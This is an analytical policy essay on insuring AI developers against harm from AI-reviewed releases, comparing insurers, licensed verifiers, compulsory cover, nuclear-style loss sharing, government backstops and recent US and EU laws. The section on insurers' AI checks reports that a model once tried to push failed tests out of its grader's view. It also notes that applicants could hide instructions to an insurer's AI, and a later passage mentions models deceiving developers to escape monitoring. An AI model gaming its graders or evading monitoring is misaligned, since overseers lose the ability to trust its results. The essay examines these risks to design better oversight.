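
### Insurers that need customers

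All these terms take the developer time and money, and a rival insurer could offer to drop them. This is most likely in a soft market, when insurers have plenty of money and compete hard for business. The lenient insurer might not suffer losses for years. In the earlier example, a developer whose reviewer misses 30% of defects has a 30% chance of going five years without a defective release.

Trout and colleagues argue that common standards help prevent a race to the bottom by setting a minimum that every customer must meet before any insurer will cover it. They also want reinsurers to demand minimum controls from insurers. This second idea is more promising because a few reinsurers stand behind many competing insurers and bear part of the loss when all of them grow lax. But reinsurers also compete, and an insurer with enough capital can keep more of the risk itself. Cyber insurers agreed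 on some required controls only after a wave of expensive claims.

### When the insurer's own check is an AI

Trout and colleagues suggest using AI agents to save labor in underwriting. They also predict that insurers will automate performance tests and red teaming. Their example is cyber insurance, where a scan now takes minutes.

If the developer's insurer follows this advice, it might use one AI agent to write updates with planted defects and send them to the developer's reviewer, and another to score the results. A third might read the application and the logs and recommend a premium, which an underwriter approves after five minutes. If all three agents run on the same base model as the reviewer, the insurer is relying on that model to assess its own safety reviews. No person has independently examined the question at any stage, even though the policy requires the developer to have people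 do so.

Some of these steps are safer to automate than others. Scoring is hardly a problem. The insurer planted the defects, so an ordinary program can count the misses without any judgment by an AI.

Having an AI write the defects is riskier, because it may leave out the kinds it is bad at recognizing. A reviewer built on the same model would probably be bad at recognizing them too, and the test would not reveal that weakness.

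Reading the logs exposes the insurer to manipulation as well as shared blind spots. The AI reviewer wrote much of what the insurer's agent would read. Opus 4.8 once set out to push failed tests beyond the part of a log that its grader could see. An applicant could also hide instructions to the insurer's AI in its own documents.

Automation also raises a legal question about what counts as adequate disclosure. Under the British Act, an insurer "knows" only what the individuals who decide on the risk know, but it ought to know information that it holds and that they can readily find. Suppose the developer hands over 50,000 pages of logs and the insurer's AI agent overlooks a warning on one of them. The developer could argue that the insurer had the information. The insurer would reply that an applicant must disclose facts in a way that is reasonably clear and accessible to a prudent insurer.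 It isn't clear how a court would apply that test if prudent insurers routinely had software that could read 50,000 pages.

A shared mistake would also affect the insurer's whole business. Human underwriters make different mistakes about different customers, but one AI underwriter may make the same mistake about all of them. An insurer with 100 similar customers could then pay hundreds of millions of dollars more than it expected, as in the earlier example of a misjudged miss rate.

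There is still a reasonable case for automation. Without an AI test, an insurer would realistically give a small customer a questionnaire rather than send a team of engineers. Even a test full of easy defects would expose a reviewer that misses them. The insurer also loses money when its AI is wrong, and claims give it evidence that doesn't depend on any AI's assessment. An insurer with many customers would notice the mistake sooner than a single developer could, but only after accidents that it was supposed to help prevent.

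### What would make the check independent?

The insurer's AI needs to make different mistakes from those the developer's AI reviewer makes. Buying it from another company may help but doesn't guarantee this, because the two models could have learned from much the same material. The insurer can measure how much their mistakes overlap by planting defects and checking which ones both miss, as it would when comparing a human panel with an AI. An AI that catches 95% of all defects but only 20% of those the reviewer missed adds little as a second check. If the reviewer misses 5% of defects, the insurer would have to plant about 1,200 to collect 60 misses, so it would make sense to pool results from all customers that use the same reviewer.

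The defects should come from several sources, including real accidents and human engineers who haven't seen what the AI proposed. The insurer, not the developer, should choose which to use and keep them secret.

Deciding who should run the tests is harder. Proeve doesn't consider an insurer's own evaluations independent and wants a separate body, like a credit rating agency, between insurers and customers. Trout and colleagues worry more about evaluators with nothing at stake, and argue that an insurer pays when it is wrong. By some estimates, Britain alone has more than 500 firms that offer assurance about AI systems, and few if any are certified by the national accreditation body.

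Both concerns are justified. An insurer that wants to make a sale may hope for a good score, and after a loss it may look for reasons not to pay. A rating agency has no claims to deny, but it may also hope for good scores if the companies it rates pay its fees, as bond issuers did before the 2008 financial crisis. As a compromise, a separate firm could run the tests and bear a fixed share of any loss caused by a reviewer it had passed. With a 2% share, it would owe $500,000 on a $25 million claim, enough to make it careful without turning it into an insurer.

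Finally, people have to check the insurer's AI. Underwriters could assess a random sample of applications from scratch, without seeing what the AI recommended. If they found no serious errors in 300 cases, the insurer could be 95% confident that its AI made them less than 1% of the time. At three days per case, this would take 900 working days, or about four full-time jobs. If those jobs cost $1 million a year and the insurer had 2,000 customers, the check would add $500 to each policy. The developer would hardly notice that on a premium of $1.3 million, but it is a third of the $1,500 that a small business might pay for $100,000 of cover.

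## Should the law require insurance, and who pays when losses exceed it?

An insurer can demand tests and records only from a developer that wants its policy. The companies that build the most powerful models may not want coverage enough to accept strict terms, and their worst accidents could cost more than they and their insurers together can pay. Some scholars therefore want the law to require insurance. Others prefer licensed private inspectors or public regulators.

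### Why a frontier developer can do without insurance

CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance seems to stop at roughly $300 million, and that Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, is unlikely to change how it reviews models just to keep a $300 million policy if it can pay five times that amount itself.

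A developer that needs proof of insurance, perhaps to satisfy a customer, can get it from a captive, an insurer that the developer owns. This sets some money aside for victims, but no outsider has a reason to insist on inspections unless the captive buys reinsurance.

Even a rich company can be judgment-proof against the largest accidents. Suppose the hypothetical developer has $2 billion in assets and faces a yearly chance of about 0.4% of the $10 billion disaster from the earlier example, for an expected harm of $40 million a year. A better review process would remove nearly all of this risk for $20 million a year. The public would gain from it, but the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $8 million a year, less than the review would cost.

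Compulsory insurance would raise that figure. The table assumes that the policy pays first and the developer's assets next, and that the insurer's premium equals the expected loss.

| Compulsory cover | Yearly cost of the disaster risk to the developer |
|---|---|
| None | $8 million |
| $300 million | $9.2 million |
| $3 billion | $20 million |
| $8 billion | $40 million |

The better process would pay for itself only with $3 billion of cover, and only if the insurer could recognize the better process and cut the premium accordingly. AI insurers now advertise limits in the tens of millions.

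Trout argues that competition and overconfidence also make frontier developers less careful than they should be. He adds that safety research has large upfront costs and rivals share its benefits. One company's disaster would also damage the whole industry's reputation, much as the Three Mile Island accident hurt the reputation of nuclear power, but no single company would bear all of that damage.

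### A mandate for catastrophes only

Compulsory insurance can be a very effective way to keep uninsured operators out. Nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers that lack liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports plummeted, according to CSIS. The rule worked because the ports checked for insurance, so a mandate for AI would also need someone to stop uninsured developers, such as a regulator with the power to block a release.

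Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, proposes a "narrow, deep and restrictive" mandate. It would apply to catastrophes, which ordinary policies typically exclude, and leave routine losses to the voluntary market.

He contrasts this with a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate. An example might be a rule that every AI company must carry $1 million of cover from any insurer, including its own captive. Thousands of companies would buy cheap policies, and no insurer would have enough at stake in any one policy to send an engineer.

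In Trout's preferred version, a single specialized insurer would cover the few large developers, and the law would bar pure captives, which insure only their parent company. The insurer would ideally be a mutual. If five developers owned it equally and one caused a $3 billion loss, each would bear $600 million.

But the same five companies compete with one another and might not want a jointly owned insurer to see their unreleased models. A monopoly insurer that badly misjudged the risk would also have no competitor whose prices might reveal the mistake.

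Trout considers the objection that a mandate could crowd out public regulation, along with worries about the insurance lobby. British boiler insurers lobbied against government inspection, which gives both concerns some basis. Trout prefers insurance to newer market-based schemes because the industry is mature, with tested companies and rules, but he doesn't compare it in detail with licensing or direct government supervision.

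### Insurance needs liability behind it

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to a suggestion that insurance could make AI companies pay for the harm they cause others even without liability. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if courts seldom hold developers responsible, a compulsory policy will be cheap no matter how dangerous the product is.

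In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the developer was careless. If the AI reviewer misses 5% of defects and the old human panel missed 10%, the developer can argue that a careful company would choose the AI. A jury might agree, and then people hurt by the defects the AI missed would recover nothing for negligence. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, would make the insurer pay for those defects too. The developer's premium would then reflect the full $1 million a year of expected harm from ordinary defects.

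In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend strict liability for a subset of AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. They would ease the rules for technology that proves safer than what it replaces, as self-driving cars may. They expect AI to make fewer mistakes from incompetence as it improves, but think that harm from misaligned systems could increase. Insurers might therefore learn little about future accidents from past ones. They also point out that a lawsuit can't deter a terrorist who misuses a model, which is an argument for making the model's developer liable instead.

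The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues against broad strict liability. According to the abstract of his paper, posted by Robinette, many accident victims already have health insurance or other cover. If a company's liability insurer also covers those injuries, the public pays for insurance twice, the second time through higher product prices. Strict liability could therefore leave people worse off unless it prevents enough harm to justify the extra cost.

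This is a good objection to compulsory cover for small injuries. It is weaker against a mandate limited to catastrophes, because a disaster that costs billions would probably include many losses that victims hadn't insured.

### Should insurers or licensed verifiers do the checking?

Another group of proposals would create independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems under a government license. In the version that Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, calls "regulatory markets", the government sets the safety results it wants and licensed private regulators compete to find good ways of achieving them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, compares his version to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

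The case for verifiers is that officials know less about AI than developers do and can't update their rules fast enough. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that the government can't run the necessary safety tests itself because they don't exist yet. Competing verifiers would have a reason to invent them.

The piece supports a federal bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would require verification of the most powerful models. Verifiers would report at least twice a year to CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* similarly describes verifiers who alert attorneys general to violations and leave enforcement to the courts.

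Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that these plans have a basic flaw. Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. He prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

Choice alone can do damage even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a particular dangerous model. If the government assigned one of them, the chance of a false clearance would be 10%. If the developer could try all five and publish only a favorable result, it would be

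$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

A developer could also shop for the most lenient insurer. That insurer would have to pay for its mistake, but perhaps not for a very long time. If a disaster has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, the insurer has about a 96% chance of collecting premiums for ten years without paying for one. When a claim does arrive, the underwriter who approved the policy may have retired, and the insurer may fail if the claim exceeds its capital. Weil's argument is therefore strongest for losses that are frequent enough to hurt a lenient insurer soon and small enough for it to survive.

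There are other ways to stop developers from choosing their assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, citing Enron as an example of what happens when overseers depend on a client's money. A fund would remove the financial pressure on assessors, but they still wouldn't lose money if they wrongly cleared a system.

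CSIS proposes combining verifiers with voluntary insurance. Underwriters often can't see which models a customer uses, how it manages them or whether its claimed safeguards exist. Licensed verifiers could check all three. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents first, partly modeled on a reporting system for aviation. The database is the cheapest of its proposals and would supply data that the others need.

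CSIS admits to "something uncomfortable" about letting insurers set public safety standards, since voters can't remove them and they care mainly about their own losses. It answers that Congress often acts too late or not at all. During decades of debate over cybersecurity laws, insurers' requirements shaped companies' practices more than legislation did, even though insurers never built the means to verify compliance.

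Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability and insurance can do much about many AI risks, and want governments to start with compulsory reporting. They welcome California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards. The law replaced an approach based on liability, and it caps the penalty at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. They think federal rules for reporting cyber attacks could have begun twenty years earlier if officials hadn't assumed insurers would collect the data.

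They concede that regulators also don't know which AI safeguards work best. Reporting would help both regulators and insurers find out. But reporting alone gives a developer only a modest reason to spend $20 million a year on better reviews when a disaster would mostly hurt strangers.

### How nuclear power shares the largest losses

A law can require only as much insurance as someone is willing to sell. In the 1950s, private insurers in the United States offered $60 million of liability cover for a nuclear plant, but manufacturers wanted protection against far larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to buy the available insurance, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two.

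Congress later replaced the government's money, for commercial reactors, with payments from the industry. The current arrangement works like this:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The plant's insurer | $500 million for each site |
| Payments after an accident | The owners of all large US power reactors | Up to about $158 million for each reactor, and no more than about $25 million of it a year |
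| Losses above both layers | Nobody automatically, though Congress has promised to consider how to compensate victims | Not fixed |

With about 95 reactors, the second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. The law allows a 5% surcharge on it, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission last adjusted the payment per reactor for inflation in 2023.

The second layer resembles a mutual insurer. A company that owns ten reactors could owe $1.58 billion for an accident at someone else's plant, so it has a strong reason to care how other companies run their reactors. The owners don't have to tie up $15 billion in advance. But victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for all the money, because the owners' yearly payments are capped.

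Claims have never reached the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, well within the first layer. The accident shows that the system can compensate people for a moderate disaster, but it has never had to cover a large one.

Critics object that the cap on nuclear liability weakens the incentive to be careful. If an accident caused $100 billion of harm, the nuclear industry would owe about $16 billion and the public would bear the other $84 billion, unless Congress intervened. The owner of the damaged plant would pay only a small part of the $16 billion.

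The cap probably matters less than this comparison suggests for a reactor owner that couldn't pay $100 billion anyway. The owner would also lose a very expensive reactor, and federal inspectors supervise the plant regardless of who insures it. But if a large AI developer had $50 billion in assets and the law capped its liability at $16 billion, the cap would reduce what it could lose in a disaster by $34 billion. Its model might also keep earning money after the accident. A cap could therefore reduce deterrence more for AI than it has for nuclear power, particularly because no public regulator supervises AI as strictly.

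Sharing losses after an accident would also be harder with so few companies. If six developers had to provide a $15 billion second layer, each would owe up to $2.5 billion. A start-up couldn't promise that much. The six might also rely on similar AI reviewers. If those reviewers missed the same problem, several developers could have accidents of their own while having to pay for one another's losses.

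### Should the government pay for what is left?

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that hit many policyholders at once, and to introduce it in stages. It cites Price-Anderson and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after insurers withdrew from terrorism cover. Under the terrorism program, the government pays most of an insurer's losses above a deductible and can later recover some of that through charges on policyholders. An AI backstop would make insurers more willing to offer AI cover, because they would know the most they could lose.

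Developers could also take less care to prevent a disaster if they expect the government to rescue victims or the industry. Economists call this charity hazard. An explicit government backstop can reduce it if the government charges for the backstop.

The hypothetical developer's $10 billion disaster shows how. Suppose the law requires $3 billion of insurance and the government covers whatever remains after the developer has spent its $2 billion:

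| Who pays | Share of the disaster | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $3 billion | $12 million |
| Developer | $2 billion | $8 million |
| Government | $5 billion | $20 million |

If the government charged $20 million a year for its share, the developer would face the full $40 million of expected harm before any accident happened. It could lower the fee by adopting the better review process. If the government charged nothing, the developer would face only $20 million, the same amount the better process costs.

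The fee would be hard to set for the same reason that insurers hesitate to sell the cover. No private company would price the top layer, so officials would have no market rate to copy. They could charge a multiple of the insurer's premium, but a premium for the insurer's $3 billion share would give them little idea whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $100 billion. Politicians would also face pressure to keep the fee low, as Michigan and Illinois did when they charged owners of rusting fuel tanks the same as everyone else.

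### What the law requires now

None of the main recent measures makes AI companies buy insurance, and none forbids them to rely on AI safety assessments.

| Measure | Main effect | Duty to insure | Limit on reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | The state designates verifiers, and companies may choose to use them | None | None |
| California's AB 1405 | Auditors must register and follow independence rules from 2029 | None | None |
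| Illinois' SB 315 | The largest developers need a yearly independent audit from 2028 | None in law firms' summaries | None in law firms' summaries |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Companies make voluntary commitments | None in law | None in law |
| European Union's product liability rules | Makers of defective software are liable without proof of carelessness from December 2026 | None | None |

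Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9. Weil's essay treats the bill as having failed and describes a version that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. The final law is weaker. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), companies don't have to hire a verifier, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. The law takes effect in January, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* explains, but the state has until 2028 to write the criteria for verifiers.

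Those criteria could still affect AI assessors. An applicant must describe the technologies and methods it plans to use, so the state could ask whether an AI will make the judgments. A verifier must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A verifier that used the developer's own model to run all its tests might fail that requirement, though the law doesn't mention this situation.

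*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) covers audits that companies need in order to comply with California law. It defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so an AI can't register as one. A registered auditor may use AI but must exercise independent professional judgment and describe any important gaps in the evidence. It also can't audit a control it designed for the customer, which could create difficulties for an insurer that helps a company meet a safety standard and then wants to perform the legally required audit.

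Illinois went further in July by requiring an audit. Its law applies to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models above a certain computing threshold. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a check on whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation, which is 0.3% of the $1 billion in property damage at which the law treats a risk as catastrophic.

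*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit tests whether developers follow the safety frameworks they wrote themselves. If a developer's framework said that an AI reviewer must approve every release, an auditor could confirm that the reviewer did so without deciding whether anyone should trust the reviewer. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but lawmakers dropped it after months of negotiation in which industry was heavily involved.

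The Illinois audit report must explain the auditor's method and carry the lead auditor's signature, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The signature makes a person responsible, but an AI could still have done most of the work. The law also bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. A liability insurer arguably has such an interest, since it loses money if the developer causes harm. The rule might therefore exclude the assessor that Weil considers most trustworthy, as well as any testing firm that agreed to bear a small share of losses.

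An insurer could still benefit from the audits by making access to the full report a condition of cover. The public gets only a redacted version, and DLA Piper (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full one. Illinois developers must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Under an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these incidents include some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. That text also exempts individual reports from public records requests, so insurers might see only the state's yearly summary.

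Other governments are trying milder rules. Connecticut's pilot program may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. In July, members of both parties introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in the House. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, but Congress hasn't passed it.

The White House accord can't compel the companies that signed it to insure, because no court can enforce their commitments. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive will have legal force for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective update injured someone, the developer couldn't escape liability just by showing that its AI reviewer was better than a human panel. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as payments that an AI agent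 sends to the wrong people. It will probably affect insurance mainly by giving companies more liability to insure.

Most of the American rules also apply to the companies that train frontier models. A smaller company that builds an agent on someone else's model and lets an AI decide whether each update is safe could fall outside the Illinois law.

### Disasters after which nobody could pay

Some AI researchers worry about disasters that could kill most people or destroy the institutions that enforce contracts. No insurer could pay claims after such a disaster, so a purely commercial premium wouldn't include the risk of one. A smaller disaster could still bankrupt the insurer, and the premium wouldn't include losses beyond what the insurer could pay.

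A government could charge AI developers a yearly fee for the risk of killing everyone and spend the money on safety research. The fee could never compensate the victims, so it would reduce harm only by changing what developers do beforehand. Its size would depend almost entirely on a guess, because no safety test can distinguish a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing everyone from a one-in-a-million chance. If officials valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, far below the figures that US agencies use, the fee would be $8 million at the lower probability and $8 billion at the higher one.

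Weil and colleagues suggest using the courts instead. They would expand punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation, to account for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. After a smaller accident, including a near miss, a court could make the company pay for the larger disaster it risked.

The size of the extra damages follows from simple division. Suppose a developer's reckless use of an AI reviewer creates $20 million a year of expected harm that neither it nor any insurer could pay for. If the same practice causes a smaller accident about once every ten years, punitive damages of

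$$\frac{\$20\text{ million}}{0.1} = \$200\text{ million}$$

for each smaller accident would make the developer face the missing $20 million a year. A company with $2 billion could pay that. If the smaller accidents happened only once every 200 years, the damages would have to be $4 billion, which would bankrupt the company and leave it with too little incentive again.

The method therefore works only if the smaller accidents that warn of a disaster are fairly common and have the same cause as the disaster. A precaution that prevented only the smaller accidents would let the developer avoid punitive damages while leaving the worst risk in place. The method would also require some states to change their insurance law. New York and California don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so an insurer there would have no reason to charge for them or to ask what the developer was doing to avoid them.
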